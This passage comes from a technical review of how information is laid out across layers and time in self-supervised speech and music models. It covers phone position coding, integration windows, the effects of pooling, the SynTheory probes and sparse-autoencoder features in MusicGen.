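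Schmitt and colleagues trace the reversal to early training. At first, the decoder reads only the first few encoder frames, probably because silence or padding makes them easy to find. The encoder learns to gather information from the whole recording in those frames. Later, the decoder begins reading a frame near the end, and the encoder moves the first piece of the transcript to that frame. The following pieces then take neighbouring positions one by one, running backwards.

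After the tenth block, a probe that looked for each word at its own time would fail because the information had moved to a different time. Nearly all of the information was still present, and the decoder could still transcribe the speech. On the harder development recordings, the best reversed model had a word error rate of 6.8 percent, compared with 5.8 percent for a model that kept the order.

Such a reversal is unlikely in the models that most layer profiles describe. Schmitt and colleagues never saw one when they added CTC, a training objective that requires the output to follow the order of the frames. Masked prediction imposes a similar constraint, since the model has to produce the content of frame 25 at frame 25. This constraint applies to the last layer, but the middle layers can still move information over shorter distances.

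### One frame, several phones

In a March 2026 study, Choi and colleagues measured how much information a single frame contains about neighbouring phones. They used the 24-layer versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, again with English speech from TIMIT and the multilingual words of VoxAngeles. They repeated their tests of phone arithmetic on the central frame of each phone, but sorted the frames by the previous or next phone instead of the current one. Some equations held for the immediate neighbours in the later layers, but almost none held for phones two positions away.

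They then computed a separate voicing vector for each position:

vₖ = average of x when phone k is voiced − average of x when phone k is voiceless

Here x is the vector of a phone's central frame, and k is the position of the phone that supplies the label (0 for the current phone, −1 for the previous one and +1 for the next). Choi and colleagues did the same for seven other features, such as nasality and lip rounding.

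In WavLM's last layer, vectors for different positions relative to the current phone were nearly orthogonal. This lets a frame represent several phones without confusing their order. If the model used one voicing direction for all positions, a voiced phone after a voiceless one would produce the same sum as a voiceless phone after a voiced one. The vectors were also shorter for phones farther from the current one, so a frame holds the most information about the current phone, less about its neighbours and little about phones two positions away.

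Orthogonality alone is weak evidence, because two random directions in a 1,024-dimensional layer typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.03. But it does rule out simple copying, because if attention just added a neighbour's vector to the current frame, v₋₁ would point in the same direction as v₀. The model must therefore transform the information as it moves it. The similarities between features also followed much the same pattern at every position, with "high" opposed to "low" and nasality close to voicing, which random directions would not produce.

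The evidence across layers is harder to interpret. Choi and colleagues found that, in every layer of all three models, vectors for related features at the same position were more similar than other pairs. But with eight features and five positions, 400 of the 720 other pairs compare a vowel feature with a consonant feature, and these are nearly orthogonal even at the same position. Part of the difference in similarity therefore comes from the type of feature rather than its position in time.

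The models differed in how far information about a phone extended in time. Choi and colleagues sampled frames from different points in a phone and its neighbours, and tested whether the arithmetic for the middle phone worked with each frame. In WavLM, the success rate was high throughout that phone, lower in the adjacent phones and near zero beyond them. HuBERT showed a similar pattern in English but a weaker one in the other languages. wav2vec 2.0 did poorly in both English and the other languages, even at layer 9, its best layer for this test. With spectrograms, the arithmetic worked only for frames within the phone itself.

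The training task may explain why frames contain information about their neighbours. When Choi and colleagues masked stretches of about 200 milliseconds, the vectors in the gap became more like those from the unmasked recording with each layer of HuBERT and WavLM. In wav2vec 2.0, the similarity peaked at an intermediate layer and then declined. Filling a gap requires information about the sounds on either side, so training a model to do it could lead the model to store that information in every frame.

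### Changes at phone boundaries

A frame could contain information from a fixed span, such as 100 milliseconds on either side, or from the previous and next phones, however long they last. To distinguish these possibilities, Choi and colleagues examined WavLM's last layer in the five frames before and after each phone boundary in TIMIT. When a voiceless phone came before a voiced one, the frames first resembled the vector for "next phone voiced" and then the one for "current phone voiced". The two similarity curves crossed at the human-annotated boundary. Over a whole sentence, the similarities often rose and fell in steps that matched the phones, although some steps were weak or irregular.

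This favours phones over a fixed span, but it doesn't show that the upper layers compute the boundaries, because the sound itself changes abruptly at most of them. Boundaries are about equally easy to find in every layer of the smaller HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, and *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* reports F1 scores of 0.65 to 0.68 for the best layers after only 100 training steps. The boundaries in WavLM's last layer may therefore come from the acoustics.

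Choi and colleagues did not change the position-specific vectors while the model ran. In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (October 2026), Momeni, Fried and colleagues did intervene on a code for position, but in a small recurrent network that takes phoneme symbols as input, not sound. The network reads a word as a sequence of these symbols and then reproduces it. The researchers also analysed brain recordings from people listening to speech, but intervened only in the network.

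Each edit replaced one phoneme in the network's stored state, for instance to turn "ant" into "ast", and counted as successful only if the whole output matched the intended non-word. Overwriting a separate subspace for each position never worked. Adding a vector for the difference between the two phonemes, scaled by position, worked in 63 percent of cases. When the added vector both shrank and rotated with each position, the edit worked in 72 percent.

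This result doesn't contradict Choi and colleagues, because the recurrent network stores an entire word in 256 numbers, whereas WavLM has 1,024 numbers for each frame and needs to separate only a few neighbouring phones. But it does show that similarity measurements can't establish that subspaces are separate. In the recurrent network, vectors for the same phoneme were also almost at right angles when its positions were far apart, yet the subspace edit failed. Only a comparable edit in WavLM would settle how it stores position.

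### A phone's changing code

Earlier work had shown that a model retains information about a phone after its sound ends. Liu and colleagues studied a recurrent network with one frame every 10 milliseconds, trained on 6,000 hours of audiobooks to predict the next 120 milliseconds of speech. They trained a separate linear decoder for each of 160 moments between 800 milliseconds before and 800 milliseconds after the start of a phone. For example, the decoder for −70 milliseconds was trained to identify a phone from the frame 70 milliseconds before that phone began.

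Phones became decodable from the model 180 milliseconds before they started and remained so for 540 milliseconds, more than six times their average length. From a spectrogram, they were decodable for 230 milliseconds, starting 110 milliseconds before they began. Coarticulation and errors in the automatic alignment probably account for much of that shorter window. The rest of the model's window must come from memory and prediction.

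Either a constant code or a changing one could explain this long window. To find out which, Liu and colleagues tested each decoder at all the other moments, a method known as temporal generalization. If the code were constant, a decoder trained 20 milliseconds after the start of a phone would still work at 150 milliseconds. With a threshold of 40 percent accuracy, phones were decodable for more than 200 milliseconds, but no single decoder worked for longer than about 100, so the direction that encoded a phone changed over time.

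This pattern would arise if the model represented a phone along different directions depending on its position. When the next phone begins, the current one becomes the previous one, so its directions would change. The two studies used different models, so this link is a conjecture. Either way, when a probe trained on the central frames of phones does poorly on other frames, the information may still be present in a different form. Training a separate probe for each moment avoids mistaking this change for a loss of information.

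Liu and colleagues also found that decoders trained on vowels between two fricatives, such as [s] and [f], transferred to varying degrees to vowels between other sounds, and relatively poorly to those between a plosive and a nasal. Decoders trained on spectrograms also did poorly in that case. Partial transfer may therefore occur because the vowels sound alike in both settings, and does not require a code that is independent of context.

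### Movement between words

French spelling lets researchers follow information from one word to another. "Livre" (book) and "livres" (books) sound the same, so a recognizer has to rely on the article, "le" or "les", to choose the spelling. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) used 1,000 recordings that contained such words and that its models had transcribed correctly. Words in these recordings lasted 369 milliseconds on average, or 19 frames.

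Context mixing is the transfer of information between frames within a layer. To measure it, Mohebbi and colleagues blocked the article's frames from contributing to the attention output, one layer at a time, and recorded how much the noun's frames changed. In a 24-layer version of XLSR-53 fine-tuned to transcribe French, the article contributed most at layers 10, 12 and 15. In a copy with random weights, the article contributed little, and by nearly the same amount at every layer.

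A probe on the noun's frames also became much better at telling singular from plural around layer 10. The difference between "le" and "les" is audible, so this information was already available earlier, in the article's frames. A rise in probe accuracy, like a fall, can mean that information has moved between frames, so the noun's frames alone don't show that the model works out grammatical number at layer 10.

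On the same task, by contrast, Whisper's encoder moved little information from the article to the noun, except for a slight increase in the last few layers of the 24-layer version. Most of the transfer took place in the decoder, between words of the transcript. When Mohebbi and colleagues silenced the article in the audio, Whisper's confidence in the noun barely changed, but it dropped when they blanked out the article in the text the decoder had already produced. For XLSR-53 and a related French model, which have no such decoder, silencing the article in the audio caused a large drop.

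These tests show that the recognizers use the article, and the blocking experiment suggests where its information moves. The tests don't show that Whisper can do without the article's sound, because the experimenters left the correct written article in place when they silenced the spoken one. Raw attention weights are easier to obtain, but they were nearly uniform across layers and would not have revealed the pattern.

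### Do deeper layers cover longer stretches of sound?

If each layer adds context, deeper layers should depend on longer stretches of the recording. Keshishian, Norman-Haignere and Mesgarani, in *Understanding Adaptive, Multiscale Temporal Integration In Deep Speech Recognition Systems* (2021), measured this in DeepSpeech2 by playing the same segment of speech twice, with different sound before and after it each time. If the segment is long enough to contain all the sound that a unit (one number in a layer's vector) depends on, the unit's responses are identical at some moment. The researchers tried segments from 20 milliseconds to 2.48 seconds long and defined a unit's integration window as the shortest segment length at which its two sets of responses reached a correlation of 0.75.

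The median window grew from 58 milliseconds in the first convolutional layer to 592 milliseconds in the last recurrent one. In an untrained copy, the recurrent layers had median windows between 167 and 204 milliseconds. Training shortened the windows in the early layers and lengthened them in the later ones, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the increase across layers.

A window of 592 milliseconds could be a fixed amount of clock time or the length of a certain number of speech units. Keshishian and colleagues separated the two by slowing speech down or speeding it up by 20 percent without changing its pitch. They summarized the result with an index:

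index = (new window / old window − 1) / (new duration / old duration − 1)

When speech becomes 20 percent longer, the index is 0 if a 500-millisecond window stays the same and 1 if it grows to 600 milliseconds, following the speech units. For slowed speech, the median index rose from 0.19 in the first recurrent layer to 0.84 in the third. The upper layers' windows therefore adjust to the speaker's pace, while the lower layers' windows mostly keep a fixed duration. A purely convolutional recognizer also had longer windows in its later layers, but they adjusted less to the pace of speech.

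Longer windows do not necessarily follow speech units. *Time-yoked integration throughout human auditory cortex* (Norman-Haignere, Keshishian and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar test with a threefold difference in speaking rate. DeepSpeech2 again shifted from clock time to speech units with depth. In recordings from 16 patients, windows in the auditory cortex lengthened from 75 to 266 milliseconds with distance from the primary auditory area, but the index was only 0.04, meaning that the windows followed clock time almost entirely. A long window in a deep layer therefore does not prove that the layer works with phones or words.

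Deeper layers of Whisper's encoder also keep less detail about a longer stretch of sound. *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance* (Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues, 2025) used the vector of the last frame in a stretch of audio to predict the spectrogram of the preceding half second. At the bottom of the 32-layer encoder, the prediction was accurate but only for the most recent sound, and in deeper layers it became less accurate and extended further back.

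Shimizu and colleagues found the same trade-off using brain recordings from nine people who had listened to a podcast. They compared each Whisper layer with spectrogram windows of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 seconds, and measured how much of the brain's response the layer and the window both explained. In deeper layers, the overlap with the shortest window shrank, while the extra overlap from the longer windows grew. The total overlap hardly declined, so a single curve for "acoustic information" would have hidden this change. Because no window was longer than half a second, the comparison can't show how far back in time the information in the deepest layers extends.

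HuBERT did not follow this pattern, because its windows were already wide at the start of the transformer. Shimizu and colleagues suspect they were widened by the long convolution that marks the positions of frames.

The amount of context that self-supervised speech models use also stops growing well before the top layer. In *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models*, Meng, Goldwater and Tang (2025) calculated how strongly a tiny change in each input frame affects a given vector, and what share of the total influence comes from frames other than the vector's own. In the 12-layer versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, this share rose until layer 7 and then levelled off. It stayed lower than in a six-layer network trained directly to recognize phones.

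The response to tiny changes may understate the effect of larger ones, but Meng and colleagues also shortened the input. A phone probe on HuBERT's ninth layer made errors on 11.9 percent of phones with the full recording and 13.7 percent with only two seconds of past sound and 0.4 seconds of future sound. Most of the information the probe needs is therefore close in time. Extra context can even make phones harder to tell apart. In *Bigger is not Always Better*, Robertson and Dunbar (2023) trained predictive models with different amounts of context and found that phones were easiest to tell apart with about 40 milliseconds of preceding sound. Beyond about 320 milliseconds, the representations became substantially worse.

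The rule that deeper layers span longer stretches of time thus describes DeepSpeech2 and Whisper better than HuBERT. The training task is a likely reason. Transcription rewards a model for combining sounds into words, whereas HuBERT is trained to predict hidden stretches of 200 or 300 milliseconds, and most of the evidence about each stretch lies just outside it. Architecture matters as well, and no study here varied it separately from the training task.

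### What pooling does to a layer profile

Averaging all the frames of a word is safest when the concept is present throughout, as a speaker's voice is. If a brief cue appears in only four of a word's 19 frames, averaging shrinks it to about a fifth of its original size and mixes in unrelated variation from the other 15. A layer that spreads the cue over the whole word will then score higher than one that keeps it in four frames, even if both contain the same information.

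Averaging can also make word information appear to increase with depth. If a layer's frames represented only the current phone, "pin" and "nip" would have almost the same average, because they contain the same phones in a different order. The averages would differ in a later layer whose frames also represented the previous and next phones along separate directions, so a probe on averaged frames would do better there. But a probe given the earlier layer's frames in order could already have separated the words.

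In *Time vs. Layer*, Engert, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how averaging over time or over layers affects predictions about the speech of people with dysarthria, a neurological speech disorder. They used a 24-layer model of the wav2vec 2.0 type to predict ratings of the speech on a seven-point scale. One version averaged over time and learned weights for the layers, while the other averaged over the layers and learned weights for the frames. For harsh voice, the lowest squared error was 0.852 when weighting the frames and 0.902 when weighting the layers. For intelligibility, which listeners judge over a whole utterance, weighting the layers was slightly better, at 0.723 against 0.733.

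The other differences were small, and neither version had a clear advantage for inappropriate silences, even though a silence occurs at an obvious point in time. The learned weighting also measured how much each value varied over the recording, so some of the gain for harsh voice may come from that measurement rather than from finding the right frames. Averaging over time evidently loses useful information about only some properties.

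Probing only the central frame avoids dilution, but that frame contains information from other frames only if attention has brought it there. This works well for phones. Choi and colleagues found that central frames supported phone arithmetic at least as well as averages did, and often better. For a word, a rise in the central frame's score reflects attention bringing information about the other phones to the middle of the word. In a model that can use only past sound, such as Gemma-4 12B, the central frame never receives information from the second half of the word, so a probe there would underestimate what every layer encodes about the word.

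In a model that uses only past and current sound, the last frame is the natural choice because only that frame can contain the whole word. In an encoder that uses sound from both directions, the last frame is unusual because it has no future context. A profile based on that frame also depends heavily on the integration window. In Whisper's first layers, the frame mostly describes the latest few hundredths of a second, so a word that lasts 369 milliseconds can't appear in the profile until the window grows in later layers. In HuBERT, whose window is wide from the start, the same word could appear at a much earlier layer, even if both models identified words equally well at their own best frames.

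Comparisons between concepts have the same problem when the pooling differs. *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* reads pitch from single frames but averages over a word to find its stressed syllable. In wav2vec 2.0, the stress score fell from 0.88 at layer 8 to 0.64 in the top layers. Because the average covers the whole word, this drop is less likely to reflect information moving between syllables than a drop measured on a single frame would be. The information could still have moved outside the word or changed form.

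Training a separate probe for each frame position at each layer would remove most of this ambiguity. A 19-frame word in a 12-layer model would need 228 probes instead of 12, but linear probes take little compute to train. The results would map the information across layers and time, making it easier to tell whether it moved to another frame or was lost.

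## Layer measurements on music models

Researchers who probe music models can easily synthesize recordings that differ in a single concept, such as chord type, but have the same instrument, loudness and rhythm. This lets them avoid the confounds that complicate the speech studies.

### SynTheory

*Do Music Generation Models Encode Music Theory?* (Wei, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) introduces SynTheory, seven synthetic datasets that each vary one musical concept. The tempo dataset consists of metronome clicks at every whole-number tempo from 50 to 210 beats per minute. The chord dataset has 13,248 clips, one for each combination of four chord qualities, 12 roots, three arrangements of the notes and 92 instruments. The others cover single notes, intervals (the distance between two notes), scales, chord progressions and time signatures.

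The researchers ran the clips through three sizes of MusicGen and through Jukebox, an older generator with 72 layers that also predicts audio codes in order. At every layer, they averaged the vectors over each four-second clip and trained a small network with 512 hidden units to predict the concept. For tempo, they trained on the middle 70 percent of the range and tested on slower and faster clicks. The table gives the score at the best layer, measured as R² for tempo and accuracy for the other concepts.

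| Concept (number of classes) | Jukebox | MusicGen small | MusicGen large | EnCodec | Hand-designed features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes (12) | 0.951 | 0.897 | 0.866 | 0.729 | 0.941 |
| Intervals (12) | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.965 | 0.997 |
| Scales (7) | 0.978 | 0.949 | 0.905 | 0.383 | 0.972 |
| Chord quality (4) | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.989 | 0.879 | 0.992 |
| Chord progressions (19) | 0.971 | 0.942 | 0.901 | 0.330 | 0.868 |
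| Tempo | 0.993 | 0.969 | 0.965 | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| Time signatures (8) | 1.000 | 0.911 | 0.905 | 0.677 | 0.833 |

The hand-designed features combine a mel spectrogram, MFCCs and chroma, which measures the energy in each pitch class. Averaged over the seven concepts, they scored 0.936, slightly above the medium and large versions of MusicGen (0.914 and 0.929) and slightly below the small one (0.950). A score near 1 on these clips is therefore weak evidence of what a model has learned, because the concepts are almost as easy to identify from the sound itself.

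Wei and colleagues plot scores by layer only as an average over all seven concepts, so the plot can't show whether chords and tempo peak at different depths. Deeper layers generally scored higher, with a slight drop near the end. In the two larger MusicGen models, scores fell steeply over the first few layers and then climbed gradually, while the small model scored high throughout.

Wei and colleagues also contrast steady concepts, such as a note or a held chord, with concepts that unfold over time. Chroma alone beat every MusicGen model on notes, scales and chords, but fell behind on intervals and chord progressions. The interval result is more simply explained by chroma discarding the octave, which makes a fifth from C up to G look the same as a fourth from G up to C. Scales also unfold over time, yet chroma handled them well, which leaves chord progressions as the main evidence for the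 contrast.

### What averaging over four seconds hides

Six of the ten major-key progressions in SynTheory contain the same four chords in different orders. In C major, one is C–G–Am–F and another is C–F–Am–G. If each frame represented only the current sound, averaging the frames would give nearly the same result for both progressions, as it would for the words "pin" and "nip".

EnCodec supplies MusicGen's input, and its vectors mostly describe local detail. Only 33 percent of the chord progressions could be identified from averages of those vectors, compared with 94 percent from averages of the small MusicGen's vectors. MusicGen's layers must therefore have added information about the order of the chords. The averages don't show which frames hold that information. Each frame might contain a trace of the previous chord, or the last frames might contain the whole sequence.

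The hand-designed features reached 87 percent partly because they include the average change from one frame to the next. Those changes add up to the last frame minus the first, so a probe can learn which chords a clip starts and ends with.

Averaging over frames can inflate a layer's tempo score. Four seconds contain about three clicks at 50 beats per minute and 14 at 210, so clicks contribute more to the average at faster tempos, even if no frame represents the tempo. EnCodec's score of 0.947 is close to those of the MusicGen layers, as one would expect if the probes were in effect counting clicks. This shortcut would fail on real music, because a slow piece can have many notes.

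SynTheory's concepts are not perfectly isolated either. The sequence A minor, F, C, G belongs to one class in the key of C major and another in the key of A minor. A probe that used only the chords could score at most about 95 percent, so Jukebox's 97 percent must partly reflect something else, such as the register of the chords.

In *Do Music Foundation Models Embed Pitch in Helical Structure?*, Yagi, Takamichi and colleagues (2026) used SynTheory's single notes to study how the layers arrange pitch. Psychologists often picture pitch as a helix, in which notes rise steadily and return to the same side after every octave. For each instrument and layer, they took the average vector for each of 36 notes, projected these vectors into three dimensions and measured how closely a helix fitted the resulting points.

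In Jukebox, pitch fit a helix best in the deeper layers, but the fit depended heavily on the sound. The score was 9.4 for a Hammond organ and 0.8 for an ocarina, and an electric guitar produced two turns per octave instead of one. Artificial tones whose components were all octaves apart gave the best fits, at layers 50 to 56, while a pure tone reached its maximum of 0.62 at layer 21. Yagi and colleagues count any score above 0.37, the score of random points, as a helix. Pure tones pass this threshold, yet the paper concludes that they do not form a helix, so the threshold is too lenient. The differences between sounds are still large, so a layer profile for pitch measured on one instrument may not hold for another.

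### MusicFM and MuQ

Zhou, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *Layer-wise Investigation of Large-Scale Self-Supervised Music Representation Models*, probed the 12-layer encoders MusicFM and MuQ, mostly on existing benchmarks. The table shows the best layer for eight of their 14 tasks.

| Task | Best layer, MusicFM | Best layer, MuQ |
|---|---|---|
| Singer | 1 | 1 |
| Pitch of a note | 1 | 2 |
| Instrument | 3 | 3 |
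| Key | 3 | 5 |
| Sound quality | 4 | 8 |
| Genre | 5 | 6 |
| Singing technique | 6 | 7 |
| Section of a song (verse, chorus and so on) | 6 | 9 |

Zhou and colleagues describe this as a progression from acoustic to semantic information. The progression depends partly on how they sorted the tasks, which was mainly by whether the labels are objective or subjective. They class singing technique and sound quality as semantic, although both are properties of the sound. If both were classed as acoustic, MuQ would have two acoustic tasks above genre. The order from pitch to key to song section depends less on such choices, and it also runs from short to long stretches of music.

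The researchers also used projection-weighted CCA to compare each layer with the model's input. Similarity fell steadily with depth in both models, without the late rise found in wav2vec 2.0. This is hard to reconcile with the view that late layers resemble the training target, since both models predict labels computed from the mel spectrogram. Similarity may keep falling because the labels are categories, and a layer can make a category easy to predict without reproducing the spectrum it came from.

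As in speech models, a single well-chosen layer usually beat a weighted sum of all layers, and the learned weights did not reliably indicate which layer to choose. With MuQ, genre classification accuracy was 85.9 percent using layer 6 alone and 82.8 percent using the weighted sum, which gave its largest weight to layer 9.

### Twelve models and fifteen tasks

Kanatas and colleagues extended the comparison to 12 models trained in three ways. Five are masked encoders: MusicFM, MuQ, two sizes of MERT, and OMAR-RQ, which predicts labels from several descriptions of the sound at once. Another five generate music token by token: three sizes of MusicGen and two of YuE, which turns lyrics into songs. The last two are contrastive encoders, which learn to give similar vectors to paired inputs. CLAP pairs recordings with captions, and Myna pairs two partly hidden views of the same track.

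The 15 tasks fall into five families. The tonal tasks are pitch, chord and key. The rhythm tasks are finding beats and downbeats (the first beat of each bar). The semantic family includes genre, emotion, tags and song sections. The remaining tasks are recognizing instruments and judging which recordings sound alike. The table shows where performance peaked, as a share of the model's depth.

| Training | Tonal tasks | Semantic tasks | Rhythm tasks |
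|---|---|---|---|
| Masked prediction | About 30% | About 53% | About 64% |
| Token by token | Towards the deepest layers | Intermediate layers | Intermediate layers |
| Contrastive | Earlier than the other tasks | Near the last layer | Near the last layer |

In a 12-layer masked encoder, these figures correspond to roughly layers 4, 6 and 8.

No single scale from simple to abstract fits this table. Chords and keys peak early in the masked encoders but deepest in the generators, so classing them as either simple or abstract fits only one of the two kinds of model. Rhythm doesn't fit the scale even within the masked encoders, where the beat peaks later than genre or mood, though most people would call it simpler.

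In both kinds of encoder, tonal information still peaks before rhythmic information, and in masked encoders semantic information usually peaks between the two. In masked encoders and generators, intermediate layers consistently outperform the last layer. Kanatas and colleagues call the orderings of task families coarse and fragile, and say these orderings don't identify the best layer for a given model and task.

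The encoders' early tonal peak may come partly from their input. In *Emergent musical properties of a transformer under contrastive self-supervised learning*, Kong, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2025) trained a small 12-layer encoder on spectrograms of four-second clips. Frames with the same harmony had similar vectors at layer 3, while a regular pattern of beats was clearer at layer 12.

An untrained copy of the network identified 29.0 percent of chords, compared with 31.9 percent for the last layer of the trained network. Training made a larger difference for beats, raising the F1 score from 0.46 to 0.72. A spectrogram shows pitches directly, and each layer adds its result to its input, so harmonic information can reach the early layers without any learning. This can't explain the layer profile of every masked encoder, because MERT takes the waveform as input instead of a spectrogram.

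MusicGen starts from EnCodec's codes, which are a poor source of tonal information. Simple averages of EnCodec's vectors identified only 38 percent of SynTheory's scales. MusicGen's own layers must therefore compute more of the harmony. MusicGen also has to predict the next sound, which depends on the next pitches, so tonal information remains useful through its last layers.

But a similar pattern appears in a model that takes musical scores as input instead of sound, so the audio codes can't be the whole explanation. *Harmonic Representations in Symbolic Music Transformers are Localized and Controllable* (2026) reports that probes separated major from minor pieces best around layers 8 and 9, with 82 percent accuracy. Accuracy on the 18 individual keys stayed low through the middle layers, rose sharply around layer 10 and reached 66 percent by layer 15.

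### Measuring layers without labels

Kanatas and colleagues also looked for measures that predict a layer's usefulness without labelled music. They computed several from 10,000 15-second clips, then checked how closely each measure's curve across layers followed the curve of task performance.

The best general measure was intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which a layer's vectors vary. A layer may have 1,024 numbers per vector while the vectors all lie near a surface with only 20 dimensions. To estimate that number, the researchers used each clip's distance to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and to its second nearest, r₂. If the clips fill d dimensions evenly,

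average of ln(r₂ / r₁) = 1/d

An average of 0.05 would therefore indicate 20 dimensions. The more dimensions there are, the more nearly equal the two distances become.

Temporal curvature measures how sharply the path of a layer's representations zₜ turns from frame to frame. It is the average angle between successive steps vₜ = zₜ₊₁ − zₜ, so it is 0 for a straight path and π for a path that reverses at every frame. A path through (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) has a curvature of π/2.

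Intrinsic dimension had a mean rank correlation of 0.76 with performance on non-tonal tasks. In the generators, it peaked in the same intermediate layers as performance on rhythm and semantic tasks. Curvature was most useful for rhythm, where layers with straighter paths did better. The correlations of curvature with beat and downbeat tracking performance were −0.69 and −0.76 in masked encoders and about the same in generators.

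These correlations are easy to overrate because two curves that both rise towards the middle of a network and then fall will correlate even if nothing else connects them. When Kanatas and colleagues controlled for depth, some of the correlations across their measures weakened or changed sign.

The measures still helped choose layers. On average, the top-ranked layer came within 1.0 percentage point of the best single layer, compared with 1.8 points for a learned weighted sum of all layers and 4.3 points for the last layer. Testing the top three layers and keeping the best reduced the gap to 0.4 points. The figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the measure for each task family after seeing which one worked best.

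Chords and beats may be better read from several layers than from one. They were the only two tasks on which trained combinations of all layers consistently beat the best single layer, by 2.7 to 4.4 points for one method. Similarly, Kong and colleagues raised chord accuracy from 31.9 to 42.2 percent by joining the vectors of four layers. The joined vectors are four times as long, which helps any probe, but beat tracking hardly improved with the same extra length. Chord information seems to be spread over several layers, so reporting only the best layer understates how much of it the others hold.

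### A measure based on transposition

The standard measures correlated weakly with performance on pitch, chord and key, sometimes positively and sometimes negatively. Kanatas and colleagues suggest this is because the measures describe the overall shape of a layer's vectors or how little the vectors change when the sound changes. Tonal tasks depend on how the vectors respond to transposition, which shifts every note by the same number of semitones.

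The researchers therefore adapted an objective from *STONE* (2024), a network that learned to estimate keys from pairs of transposed excerpts. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to turn a clip's vector into 12 positive numbers z₀ to z₁₁ that add up to 1, one for each pitch class. A Fourier transform reduces these to a single complex number:

ẑ = Σ zₚ · e^(−2πi · 7p/12)

The phase of ẑ is an angle, so it gives each clip a position on a circle. The factor 7, the number of semitones in a fifth, arranges the pitch classes in circle-of-fifths order (C, G, D, A and so on), which places keys that share many notes next to each other.

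The probe also processes a copy of the clip transposed by k semitones. If it responds correctly, the phase should change by −2π · 7k/12. For a shift of three semitones, this gives

−2π · 21/12 = −3.5π

Adding two full turns, or 4π, leaves π/2, a quarter of a circle. This matches the circle of fifths, where E flat, three semitones above C, is three steps away (C, F, B flat, E flat), a quarter of the 12 steps. A shift of seven semitones, from C to G, gives −π/6, a single step in the other direction.

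The layer's score is 1 − d/2, where d is the typical straight-line distance between the predicted point and the correct point on a circle of radius 1. Perfect predictions score 1. Random angles would score about 0.29, so a score near that is not evidence of tonal structure.

This measure was the only one to correlate positively with all the tonal tasks. Across layers, its mean correlation was 0.87 for pitch, 0.83 for key and about 0.6 for chords. The figure for chords may be lower because chords change within a clip, but each clip has only one vector. The measure also ranked different models fairly well, which the others did not do reliably. It needs no labels, but it does need a trained probe. Because the probe's task is close to estimating a key, the measure's success with keys is less surprising than intrinsic dimension's success with genre or mood would be.

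### A key, or a tally of chords?

A probe may score well on key because the layer represents key, or only because the layer represents chords and the probe combines them. In *From Isolated Feature to Orbits*, Lin and Xia (2026) examined this in MuQ and MusicFM with sparse autoencoders. They made three copies of each recording, one semitone apart, and trained a separate autoencoder on each transposition. The three autoencoders had to activate the same feature numbers at every moment. As a result, feature 17 in the second autoencoder, for example, tends to mean the same as feature 17 in the first, one semitone higher.

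The researchers then searched the first autoencoder for the feature with the most similar direction. If that was feature 305, then 305 is the transposed version of feature 17. Repeating the step from 305 gives the next feature in the chain, and some chains return to their starting feature after 12 steps.

Both models had such a ring for major chords and another for minor chords. In MuQ, Lin and Xia also found a ring related to the key. Its features respond to the chord on the fourth note of the major scale, so one of them is active on E flat chords when the key is B flat major. They found no ring for the home chord of the key, although a linear probe could detect that chord to some extent.

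Applying fixed rules from music theory to MuQ's chord features identified 64.1 percent of the keys in a collection of 5,434 recordings, almost as many as the 64.9 percent identified by S-KEY, a system built for the task. A probe on an averaged clip could also infer the key from chord features, so the probe's success doesn't show that the layer itself represents a key. The missing rings are weaker evidence, because an autoencoder can fail to find a feature that exists.

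Averaging may therefore help explain why performance on tonal tasks peaks in early encoder layers. Once a layer's frames encode the current chord, their average over a clip contains a tally of chords, and a key probe can succeed without anything added by later layers. Beat tracking requires the time of each beat, which a tally doesn't include, so it benefits from layers that compare one moment with another.

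The same issue affects the comparison between encoders and generators. For their label-free measures, Kanatas and colleagues averaged the frames of the encoders but took only the last frame of the generators. The last frame can provide a tally of the chords only if the model has gathered information about the earlier ones there, which may happen only in deeper layers. The choice of frames probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since Yagi and colleagues averaged over time and still found pitch clearest in Jukebox's deeper layers.

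### Sparse autoencoders on MusicGen

Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025), in *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, looked for concepts in MusicGen without choosing them in advance. They ran about 160,000 clips through the model, most around ten seconds long, without a text prompt. They trained sparse autoencoders on layers 2, 12, 24, 36 and 46 of the large model and layers 2, 6, 12, 18 and 22 of the small one. Each autoencoder had either 4 or 32 times as many features as its layer has dimensions, with 32 or 100 features active at a time.

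The researchers kept only features that were active in 1 to 25 percent of the clips. This left 4,697 features, of which 4,527 came from the large model. The number of features depended strongly on the settings, and layer 2 of the large model yielded from 12 to 2,344.

The upper limit also affects which concepts can appear. A feature counted as active in a clip if it responded at any moment, and most ten-second clips probably contain a C somewhere, so a feature for the note C would exceed the 25 percent limit and drop out. The examples that Singh and colleagues describe are mostly instruments, styles and textures, such as taiko drums, baroque harpsichord, hardstyle techno and electronic beeps. MusicGen may still have features for common notes and chords.

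To name a feature, the researchers took the ten clips that activated it most. They asked Gemini, a language model that accepts audio, to describe what the clips had in common, and collected tags from Essentia, a set of music classifiers. CLAP then scored how well each label matched the clips. Separately, 80 people listened to three clips per feature, chose the best label and rated their confidence. Their confidence averaged 3.96 out of 5 for Essentia's tags and 3.19 for Gemini's descriptions.

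These checks show that, for many features, the strongest examples sound alike. Nobody tested the labels on weaker examples or new clips, so the checks don't show whether a feature responds whenever its concept occurs.

In the large model, labels fitted better in deeper layers, although layer 2 had by far the most features. Singh and colleagues take the better fit as a sign that later layers hold more interpretable features. But CLAP learned from captions, which mention genres and instruments far more often than chord types, so the score may rise only because deeper features are closer to what people write about music.

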